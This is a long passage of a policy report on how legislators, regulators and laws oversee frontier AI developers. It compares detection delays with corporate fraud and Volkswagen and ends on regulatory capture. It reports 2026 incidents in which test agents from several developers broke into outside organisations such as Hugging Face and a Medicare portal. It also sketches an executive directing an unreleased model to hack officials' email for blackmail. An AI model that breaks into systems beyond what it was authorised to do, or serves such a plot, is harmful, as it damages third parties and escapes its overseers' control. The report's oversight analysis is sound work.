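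Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman on 9 September with 16 questions and a request for documents by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He relied heavily on an assessment by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit organisations that study AI risks. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and Hawley complained that they could not query the model behind 95% of the attack activity. He also wrote that OpenAI had known of the rogue behaviour and let its tests continue. The assessment did not determine when the company found out, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes, so he needed the requested documents to establish this.

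The subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September, the day before OpenAI's answers were due. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that companies now rely on AI to monitor other AI because the agents do too much, too fast, for people to follow in detail. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps, according to Krishnan (2026) in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported that Hawley promised a bill to make companies liable for agents they design recklessly, and to let prosecutors charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes but did not create reasonable safeguards. The public has seen no reply from OpenAI to his 16 questions.

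The FTC has stronger powers. A senior official confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. In mid-October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, and planned to send others to third parties, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also intends to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

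A company can ask the FTC to narrow such a demand, but if the company refuses to answer, the agency can go to court without a vote in Congress. The answers are confidential, so outsiders can't tell what the FTC has received. Its inquiries can be slow. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2023 that the FTC was investigating OpenAI over possible harm to consumers, and two years later no public case had followed. The current investigation is also about consumer protection, so investigators might ask whether a company misled its users about safety, but they have less reason to ask who inside it controls the unreleased models.

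California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 1 October, and a coalition from 15 states, led by Iowa's attorney general, wants information about the Hugging Face attack, CNA reported.

The Australian Parliament has obtained more in public than any of them. Its Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence began questioning OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in Sydney on 6 October, after the government revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a website of Medicare, the national health insurance system. Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), and an Australian committee has no practical way to compel a foreigner who stays abroad. Altman sent OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised.

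Kwon told the committee that OpenAI was reviewing its tests back to November 2025 and had notified more than 100 organisations. He said it now monitored training in real time and had therefore been able to warn the New South Wales government of another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. The committee could question him closely only because OpenAI had already reported the Medicare breach. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered that breach without OpenAI's email about it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

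On 23 November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach at one senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out in chronological order. The messages came from the government's files and include what OpenAI sent to officials, but not its internal discussions.

The inquiry also moved quickly, leading to a government commitment five weeks after the hearing. The committee sent early recommendations to the prime minister on 12 October, and on 10 November the government announced that it would introduce mandatory safety rules for frontier developers. The committee has since published a final report with 46 recommendations, none of which changes the law by itself, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Legislation is due in 2027. US senators have questioned AI executives since 2023 without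 securing a similar commitment.

### Subpoena power from January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 (AP, *Democrats win the US House and Senate*). The next day, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) put the party at no fewer than 54 of the 100 Senate seats and about 255 of the 435 House seats. *Subpoena Season Opens January 3*, by the lawyer Mitch Jackson (2026), later put it at 56 Senate seats.

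When the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, Democrats will take over the committee chairs and their subpoena power, so Casar and his colleagues will no longer need Johnson's help. Hawley will lose his chair, and his inquiry will continue only if a Democrat takes it up. That seems possible because Democrats on his panel shared many of his concerns.

Democrats are expected to question Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about their products, according to a Punchbowl News report quoted in Common Dreams' *Incoming House Oversight Chair Has Two Words for 'Trump Crime Family'*. But AI safety will compete for attention with the president's finances, immigration enforcement and the Iran war. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) keeps a list of the technology inquiries that lawmakers have promised. On 23 November the incoming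 Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, promised an inquiry into Nvidia and the Commerce Department, mainly over alleged corruption.

AI companies may still receive more subpoenas than these priorities suggest. According to National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress*, if the administration refuses to hand over documents, investigators may turn to companies, which risk more by refusing. A developer that has just gone public, or is about to, would presumably want to avoid a contempt vote.

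The Justice Department will still answer to Trump, however, and could decline to prosecute an executive he favours. The Senate could go to court itself to enforce a subpoena, but if a company resisted for as long as Backpage did, a subpoena issued in January 2027 would not produce documents until around the end of that year. Passing new laws will be harder still, because Trump has vowed to veto Democratic bills and overriding him takes 67 votes in the Senate. The election therefore improves Congress's chances of finding out what companies are doing much more than its ability to stop them.

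### Duties that begin at a threshold

A subpoena is useful only to someone who already knows what to ask. Several newer laws, including California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU's AI Act, instead require large developers to report regularly. They identify these developers by the computing power used to train a model, by revenue, or by both. The table compares the California, New York and EU laws.

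| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10²⁶ operations in training; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | 10²⁵ operations |
| Main reports | Safety framework; report on each new model; serious incidents within 15 days | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours | Notice of passing the threshold; technical documents on request; serious incidents without undue delay |
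| Internal use | Framework must cover it; regular summaries of risk assessments | Follows California's approach | Mostly outside the act if the model never reaches the market |
| Recipient | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
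| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |

The computing threshold excludes almost everybody. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so reaching 10²⁶ takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

The computing threshold is equivalent to 29,000 chips running for 100 days. California's law counts later fine-tuning towards the total and covers a developer from the time it begins training, so a company cannot avoid the law by leaving a model unfinished.

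The revenue test is easier to escape, because it depends on what a company sold in the previous year. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that intends to build superintelligent AI before selling any product, at $32 billion in April 2025. Such a company would not be a "large" developer in California until it had revenue, however much computing power it bought. This gap is serious because Stix and colleagues predict that developers will keep their best systems to themselves, and a company funded by investment instead of sales could fall outside the rules about internal use.

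The American fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $63,000 a minute, so the maximum California fine equals about 16 minutes of revenue. At that rate, a fine of three per cent of a full year's revenue would be nearly $1 billion, a substantial sum even for Anthropic.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Mother Jones that the state laws mostly require companies to write their own safety plans and follow them. The criticism is fair, but a published plan gives outsiders a standard to hold a company to. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied it. The group could make the accusation because the framework and the model's safety report were both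 public. It could not have made the same accusation about a model that OpenAI had kept internal.

### How much of the internal blind spot remains

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues described internal deployment as a blind spot, which they attributed mainly to policymakers' focus on releases. Models used only inside a company might have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than public ones, and might do more sensitive work, such as AI research. Outsiders knew too little about this to judge the risks.

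Industries that handle pathogens, new chemicals or pesticides face controls before anything goes on sale, including limits on internal access. Under US rules for the most dangerous pathogens, for example, each person who wants access must first pass a federal security check. No comparable rule requires a government to approve the people who may use a frontier AI developer's most capable model.

California partly addresses the problem by requiring the quarterly summaries described earlier. But its law defines "deploy" as making a model available to someone outside the company, so the public report on a new model is due only when outsiders get access. A model that stays internal may never have one. New York's law, which lawmakers amended to resemble California's, has the same basic design.

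The EU's act is weaker on this point, despite its lower threshold and larger fines, because its duties mostly depend on placing a model on the market. According to an explanatory passage in the act, a model should not count as placed there if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a company's products might well be essential to them, and so fall outside this exemption. Under the EU's code of practice, developers are to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but signing the code is voluntary.

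Stix and colleagues had gone further, recommending that companies write a safety report before using an advanced model internally, share it with selected staff and government agencies, and set rules about who may use the model and for what. Of these measures, the laws have come closest to adopting the safety report. The rules about who may use a model are the ones that would constrain insiders, but they remain largely up to the company.

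### Whether a report would expose an insider

The reports these laws require mainly concern accidents, theft and misuse by outsiders. Suppose a chief executive has sole access to an unreleased model and tells it to break into the email accounts of officials who oversee his company, so that he can blackmail them. He would be committing several crimes but would probably not trigger a report under California's AI law.

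Stealing emails would not normally cause anything close to the casualties or damage that the law requires for a catastrophic risk. The law's definition also covers cyberattacks only when a model carries them out with no meaningful human oversight. An attack that the executive supervised himself would therefore fall further outside the definition, although it may be more dangerous to a democracy than one that a model carries out without anyone directing it.

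The law's list of critical safety incidents would not cover his conduct either. It includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but this model would be obeying the head of the company. It also includes unauthorised access to the model's weights that results in death or injury, but he could authorise his own access. A large developer must also explain how it protects unreleased weights from "internal or external parties", which covers threats from staff as well as outsiders. But this protection, too, is against unauthorised changes and transfers.

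The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. Reading officials' private correspondence might qualify if the act covered the model. But the executive runs the company that would have to report it.

The laws could still make it harder for an insider to hide a dangerous capability. Somebody has to prepare the quarterly summary, and he would have to mislead that person or persuade her to help. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the summary could later become evidence against him. The laws work best when his project involves a danger that the company already has to assess, such as a model's ability to attack computer networks, but they don't require it to assess whether a model is loyal to one person.

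The Australian committee's proposal for embedded evaluators would come closer to exposing a chief executive who was using a model no one else could access. Piper Alderman reports that these independent experts would have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems and activities, and could work through a network of AI safety institutes if the company trained its models abroad. They would not depend on the executive for their jobs, and with the right permissions they might see that one account was using such a model. But ordinary employees can't see everything the chief executive does, so the evaluators would also need the right to inspect his use of the models.

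## How long misconduct and incidents stayed hidden

An evaluator inside an AI developer would help only if she noticed misuse early enough for somebody to stop it. There is no public record of executives misusing a frontier model, so nobody can directly measure how long it takes to notice. The closest evidence comes from corporate fraud, Volkswagen's rigged emissions tests, and a series of accidents in 2026 in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers.

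### How much fraud nobody finds

The 2010 study of who exposes fraud could count only frauds that had been exposed. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023), by the same three researchers, tries to estimate the rest using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States. Andersen had audited Enron, whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001, and about a fifth of large listed US companies. All of these companies came under suspicion and had to find new auditors, who were afraid of missing another Enron. Reporters and short sellers had the same reason to look closely at the companies.

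The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted misconduct that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Their estimate depends on two assumptions:

- Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies.
- The extra scrutiny exposed everything the former clients had done.

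If both are true, the share of ordinary misconduct that gets caught is the exposure rate at the other companies divided by the rate at the former clients. The paper's totals and ratios imply that 51 former clients and 117 other companies had to correct their accounts for more than clerical errors:

117 ÷ 2,404 = 4.9%

51 ÷ 353 = 14.4%

4.9% ÷ 14.4% = 0.34

Ordinary scrutiny therefore caught about a third of these misstatements. The same calculation gives 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed, 0.47 for those that led to shareholder suits and 0.52 for those that led to SEC accounting cases. The researchers' best estimate is 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). It combines only the corrected accounts and the frauds that auditors exposed, because new auditors were most likely to find those.

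The evidence supports the first assumption well. On eight measures of actual or likely misconduct in 1998–2000, Andersen's clients did no worse than other companies. The two groups also showed no reliable difference in 2004–2006, after the suspicion had faded. The second assumption is almost certainly false, but this makes the estimate conservative, because if the new auditors missed some frauds, ordinary scrutiny catches even less than a third. A bigger worry is that the figure of 0.29 rests on only 21 frauds, apparently seven of them at former Andersen clients.

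The researchers also estimate that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. They took the share of companies with a fraud that later came to light, 3.4%, and divided it by 0.33. Using the 0.47 they found for shareholder suits would have given about 7%. They consider 0.47 too high because those suits include misconduct such as price-fixing, which a new auditor has no role in uncovering.

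These results suggest that intense scrutiny can find much of the misconduct that ordinary scrutiny misses. Watchers found two to three times as much when they had a strong reason to examine a company, but they had that reason only because of the scandal at Enron.

The study does not clearly show that larger companies are easier to catch. The researchers repeated the calculation for listed companies with less than $750 million in assets. Shareholder suits caught a smaller share of fraud at these companies (0.29, against 0.47 at large ones), probably because lawyers earn less from suing them. But the estimates for corrected accounts (0.42 against 0.34) and SEC cases (0.64 against 0.52) were slightly higher for the smaller companies. Even the smaller companies had auditors and public shareholders, so these figures are a poor guide to how easily a dozen people with a stolen model would be caught.

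Fraud is also an imperfect stand-in for a power grab. In both this study and the 2010 one, fraud means allegedly misleading investors. Auditors read a company's accounts every year, and lawyers look for misstatements whenever its share price drops sharply. An executive could misuse a model without falsifying any accounts, which would make him harder to catch than a fraudster. But employees who tolerate misleading accounts might refuse to help overthrow a government. Nobody knows which difference matters more, so the one-third figure is not an estimate of the chance of catching a plot.

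### Volkswagen's nine years

Volkswagen, a listed German carmaker, hid misconduct that started in its engineering department. In 2006 its engineers realised that a new diesel engine could not meet US pollution limits in the way the company wanted. They designed software that recognised official tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests. Cars with the software went on sale in the United States in 2008, and Volkswagen sold about 11 million of them worldwide.

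The first outside evidence against Volkswagen came from a non-profit research group that hoped to show that diesel cars could be clean. The group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure exhaust fumes on the road. In March 2014, the engineers presented results showing that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

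California's air regulator then questioned Volkswagen, which blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a repair that did not solve the problem. The regulator tested the cars again. It and the federal Environmental Protection Agency would not approve the company's new diesel models for sale until they had an explanation. An employee told Californian officials the truth in August 2015, against his superiors' instructions, and the company formally admitted it on 3 September. The federal agency told the public 15 days later.

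Volkswagen's emissions deception lasted more than seven years before outsiders had evidence of it, and the company took another 17 months to confess. Many people seem to have known something was wrong. Volkswagen later admitted that about 40 employees had destroyed documents, and German newspapers reported that Bosch, which supplied the software, had warned in 2007 that using it this way would be illegal.

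The case shows that a large listed company can keep a secret for years, though one famous case cannot show how long concealment usually lasts. The secret ended because the university's engineers could get hold of a car and drive it, and because the regulators could keep the next model off the market. Nobody outside a developer can borrow an unreleased AI model, and the developer does not need approval from any US agency before using one.

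### Five cases from 2026

The AI cases were much shorter. They are also better documented, because some of the companies published detailed accounts.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face told the public on 16 July, before anyone had established whose agents they were. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself.

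Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to find the problem. Around 26 May, 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face began, an internal team saw an agent accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June an alarm went off, but the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. After another alarm on 5 July, staff took a compromised system offline, and testing resumed on 7 July. Outsiders know about the missed warnings mainly because OpenAI described them. The company asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

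The Australian breach took far longer to emerge. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a Medicare statistics portal on 19 June, Australian time. According to government messages reported by Information Age, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, but the agency did not notice the email until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

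Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and by the next day had found that its models had broken into three organisations. The first breach happened in April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Anthropic told the victims on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

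The other two cases reached the public through the press. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Before Meta confirmed it, the technology news site The Information had reported the breach, citing people familiar with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. Irregular, the security firm that ran the test, told Google in late July, but Google said nothing publicly until the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*.

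| Case | Event | Company knew | Victims or authorities heard | Public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australian prime minister |
| Anthropic, three organisations | First in April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
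| Meta, one company | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August | The Information, then Meta |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July | July | 18 September | *Wall Street Journal*, then Google |

The next table gives the delays in days. Where a source gives only a month, the delay is shown as a range covering every possible date in that month. "Late July" means 21 to 31 July.

| Case | From event to company knowing | From company knowing to victims hearing | From company knowing to public learning | From event to public learning |
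|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | At most 54 | At least 29 | At least 43 | 97 |
| Anthropic, first breach | 85–114 | 3 | 6 | 91–120 |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google | 51–91 | Unknown | 49–59 | 110–140 |

The date victims heard about the Gemini breaches is uncertain. Irregular says it informed Google and the affected organisations in July, according to BOL News' *Google Gemini hacks three companies during security test*. Google says it also told federal authorities but doesn't say when.

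Meta's dates are the least clear. The company says Irregular notified it immediately after the incident, according to Financial Express' *How Meta’s AI breached a real-world corporate network*. But Irregular took about two months to tell Google about the Gemini breaches, so "immediately" may only mean that Irregular told Meta as soon as Irregular discovered the problem.

### Who noticed first

Hugging Face is the only victim known to have noticed an intrusion before anyone told it. OpenAI found the Medicare breach and Anthropic found its own three breaches by searching their records, while Irregular alerted Meta and Google. No regulator, auditor or investor was the first to detect the problem in any of the five cases. A government body came closest in a separate incident described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute reported on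 4 August that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet, but this happened during a test the institute was running.

Much of this detection seems to have started with Hugging Face. Its discovery and OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records, and within two days Anthropic found breaches dating back to April. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* says OpenAI launched a wider search partly because of Hugging Face. That search found the Medicare breach. Irregular told Google about the May breaches after the news from Hugging Face. As with Arthur Andersen's clients, a scandal prompted people to look, and they found misconduct that had been there for some time.

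Anthropic's quick search is good news for scrutiny. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that it covered more than 141,000 test runs. An old breach can evidently come to light quickly if the company has kept its records and someone decides to search them. In these cases the company made that decision, but an executive hiding something could refuse to order a search, limit it to certain dates or delete the records first.

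Detection also did little to stop the incidents. Hugging Face ended the intrusion into its own systems. Google says Gemini withdrew once it identified the companies it had reached as real. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach almost two months after it happened.

### Listed companies and the duty to disclose

Google and Meta have publicly traded parents, while OpenAI and Anthropic were private when they disclosed these breaches. Being publicly traded did not lead to faster disclosure. Google took longer to inform the public than either private company, and both Google and Meta confirmed their cases only after reporters found out. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google told the *Journal* it saw no need to disclose the breaches because they caused no harm, and that it did not regard them as a failure of the model's alignment.

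Securities law probably did not require any other disclosure. The Form 8-K rule on cyberattacks covers harm to the listed company's own systems and information, not harm its software does to others. Google's parent, Alphabet, is also so large that the breach of three outside companies would have to be very serious to be material to its investors.

No law appears to have compelled any of the five public disclosures. Most of the categories on California's list of critical safety incidents probably don't cover these breaches, and the state keeps such reports confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies filed any. OpenAI had little choice about disclosing the Hugging Face attack, because Hugging Face had already made it public and was investigating it. Anthropic was freer to stay silent, but it published its findings and urged other developers to search their own records.

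A stricter reporting deadline would have shortened some of the delays but not the longest ones. In the Medicare case, the 97 days included up to 54 days before OpenAI recognised the breach, at least 29 more before it emailed the agency, and 14 while the Australian government checked the information and prepared its announcement. Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A 15-day limit like California's would have cut the wait for the email by about half. It would not have shortened Anthropic's delay, because such laws count from the day a company discovers an incident, and Anthropic told its victims three days after identifying the breaches. Most of its delay came before it identified them. Real-time monitoring, which OpenAI has since adopted, can shorten the time before discovery.

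### Cases that are still missing

These five cases are too few to give a reliable average, and they are not independent. Irregular was involved in the tests behind the Anthropic, Meta and Google breaches, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model had also compromised an outside organisation during one of Irregular's tests. One firm's faulty set-up may therefore account for much of the table.

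The table omits any breach that is still secret, which makes the delays look shorter than they are. A breach from May that nobody had revealed by 1 December would have stayed hidden for at least 184 days, longer than any case listed. Such cases may well exist. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Irregular published findings from its investigation without saying how many incidents there had been. Engadget also mentions an OpenAI breach in May of RubyGems, a software distribution service, which the company revealed only later.

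All five were also accidents, and the companies had reasons to report them. A victim might have traced the intrusion, and a company that came forward could present itself as responsible and blame a faulty test. An executive who deliberately sent an agent into an official's email would have none of these reasons. He might also leave fewer traces, since he could choose the targets and tell the agent to avoid attention. Such a plot would therefore probably stay hidden longer than the accidents did.

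### What a developer gains in four months

A delay of three or four months is short by the standards of corporate fraud, but AI changes quickly. One common measure of progress is the length of the tasks that the best models can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that this length was doubling every 4.2 months, and in June Anthropic gave a figure of roughly four months. With a doubling time of 122 days, the growth during a delay of d days is:

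growth = 2^(d ÷ 122)

For the 97 days of the Medicare case, this gives a factor of 2^0.80, or about 1.7. If the best models could complete ten-hour tasks when the agent entered the portal, they could complete 17-hour tasks by the time Albanese announced it. The ten days of the Hugging Face case give growth of 6%, and Google's 110 to 140 days give a factor of 1.9 to 2.2. At the same rate, the 17 months between the first evidence against Volkswagen and its admission would give a 19-fold increase.

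These figures are rough. METR, whose tests are the basis of this measure, considers its results unreliable for tasks longer than about 16 hours, and a model that can work for twice as long is not twice as able to seize power. Watchers can also use better AI to search records. But insiders get a new model first, so outsiders who learn of a breach after four months may be investigating a system the company has already replaced. Google said the Gemini model in its case was not its latest.

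The problem would be much worse if AI research sped up as much as Davidson thinks possible. Google's delay was about as long as the four-month burst of progress in his scenario. Insiders who hid their actions for that long could have the stronger models before anyone outside knew they needed to be stopped.

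## How companies can weaken the bodies that watch them

The Google and Medicare breaches stayed out of public view for months without any sign that a company had pressured a regulator. Insiders who did apply pressure might gain more time. They have money, well-paid jobs to offer and knowledge that officials lack, and they could use some of this head start to make scrutiny slower or gentler.

### What counts as capture

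George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself, and that the state designs and runs it mainly for the industry's benefit rather than to protect the public. He wrote that an industry may want subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. The public loses more than the industry gains, but each voter loses too little for it to be worth studying the rules on, say, oil imports.

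One of Stigler's tests concerned trucks, which by the early 1930s were taking short-distance freight from the railways. Every state limited their weight. Stigler reasoned that railways with mostly long hauls had less to fear from trucks, so states with such railways would have looser limits. He found that each extra 100 miles in a state's average rail haul went with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks, after allowing for the number of trucks on farms and the quality of the roads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

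Later writers disagree about how much influence counts as capture. In a 2006 review of the research, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó gave two definitions. The broad one covers any effect that special interests have on any act of the state. In the narrow one, as *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* paraphrases it, regulated firms influence and manipulate the authorities meant to supervise them. The narrow definition is more useful here because the broad one would include every successful letter to a minister.

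*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines regulation as captured only if it turns away from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly", and the industry intends this and acts to bring it about. Wallach quotes this definition in a review of the book. To prove capture, someone must therefore say what the public interest required, show that policy moved from there towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry's own efforts plausibly caused the move.

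Most accusations of regulatory capture fall short of proof. In 2011 a member of the US communications regulator, who had cast a pivotal vote in several industry-friendly decisions, left for a senior job at Comcast, a company the agency regulated. Carpenter and Moss consider capture plausible in such cases, but they compare the evidence to witnesses having seen a murder victim quarrel with his son, which only makes the son a suspect.

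This rule is sensible for scholars, but it is hard to satisfy because an executive who had bought an official's help would conceal the evidence of intent. A lack of proof is therefore only weak evidence that nothing happened.

Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation or a different system, from weak capture, in which regulation still helps but less than it should. Only strong capture would support the view that oversight ends up protecting AI companies' insiders. Under weak capture, scrutiny would still reduce the insiders' head start, but by less than it otherwise would.

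### Five routes to influence

Companies use money to influence regulators mainly through politicians. A company cannot legally pay an SEC official, but its executives and political committee can donate to the legislators who set the SEC's budget, and it can hire lobbyists to meet with them.

Jobs for officials attract more suspicion, though their effect is less clear. An official who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it, or she may pursue tough cases to show future employers her skill. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), a study of SEC lawyers by Ed deHaan and colleagues, on the whole found more evidence of toughness than of leniency. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, mentions a top aide to the Senate's majority leader who became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was then the only company with two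 representatives at the first of the leader's forums on AI. The paper also reports that Cédric O, a former French minister, joined the start-up Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company.

Control of information matters more in AI than in most industries, because developers know far more about their models than any official does. They can withhold information or share it selectively. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds", where they can always produce more statistics than their opponents.

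Officials may also come to share the industry's outlook without being paid or deceived. An essay in ProMarket, written for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article, rejects his thesis and argues that regulators nearly always care whether a rule will do good. If that is right, it matters where they get their beliefs. A company would not need to bribe officials if it persuaded them that safety rules would let China win the AI race.

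Finally, companies can weaken a body that depends on them. Delaware gets a large part of its revenue from companies that incorporate there. After Musk moved Tesla and SpaceX to Texas and other companies threatened to leave, Delaware passed its 2025 law narrowing shareholders' access to company records. CNBC reported that a law firm that had represented Musk and Tesla helped draft the law. This case meets more of Carpenter and Moss's standard than most, because the policy changed and companies had plainly wanted it to. The law's supporters would dispute that it meets the rest, since they said that Delaware's courts had become too favourable to shareholders who sue and that the change restored a balance.

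A government can depend on an AI supplier. If its armed forces rely on one company's models, a regulator who wants to suspend those models has to consider what the armed forces would do without them.

### Measured effects on fraud detection and merger review

Three studies estimate how political influence affects bodies that also watch AI companies. One of them, *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection* (2011) by Frank Yu and Xiaoyun Yu, compares companies that lobbied with companies that did not, using large frauds that came to light between 1998 and 2004. The lobbying companies' frauds stayed hidden 117 days longer on average, and regulators were 38% less likely to detect them. Fraudulent companies also spent 29% more on lobbying during their frauds than at other times.

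A 117-day delay could matter a great deal in AI, because the best models recently took slightly longer than that to double the length of the tasks they can complete.

However, lobbying may not have caused the delay. Large, complicated companies lobby more, and their accounts are harder to read. A company in trouble may also lobby for help with the same problem that led it to cheat. The sample contains only detected frauds, so if lobbying helps some companies escape detection for good, the true effect is larger than 117 days.

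In *Political Connections and SEC Enforcement* (2014), Maria Correia measured companies' political connections by their long-term campaign contributions and lobbying. Well-connected companies were less likely to face SEC enforcement and received smaller penalties when they did. The link to lenient treatment was stronger for contributions to politicians in a good position to put pressure on the SEC, and for payments to lobbyists who had once worked there. Well-connected companies might have behaved better or hired better lawyers, but good behaviour would not easily explain that pattern.

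*The Politics of M&A Antitrust* (Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao, 2020) found that merging companies received more favourable antitrust reviews if they were based in the districts of powerful members of Congress on the committees that oversee the antitrust agencies. To test whether the connection itself made the difference, the researchers used changes in committee membership, which happen for reasons unrelated to any one merger. Companies also seldom move their headquarters to gain a friendly committee member. Of the three studies, this one has the most convincing evidence about cause, but it is less informative about harm, because a quick approval is a problem only if the agency should have looked for longer.

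All three studies concern ordinary companies, and none covers anything like a plot to seize power. A senator who would call an agency about a local employer's merger might be horrified by such a plot, but he might not know about it, because an executive asking for his help would presumably describe the matter as a burdensome investigation.

Companies with political connections appear to have obtained gentler treatment under securities and antitrust law. Both are general laws, which complicates one proposed remedy. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) prefers to rely on general law, since "fraud is still fraud", and argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to favour its largest companies, which are organised enough to shape them.

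### Wirecard and the regulator that pursued its critics

Wirecard, a payments company based near Munich, joined Germany's main share index in 2018. On 30 January 2019 the *Financial Times* reported allegations, based on a whistleblower's documents, that a Wirecard executive in Singapore had used forged contracts. Singapore police raided the company's offices there about a week later.

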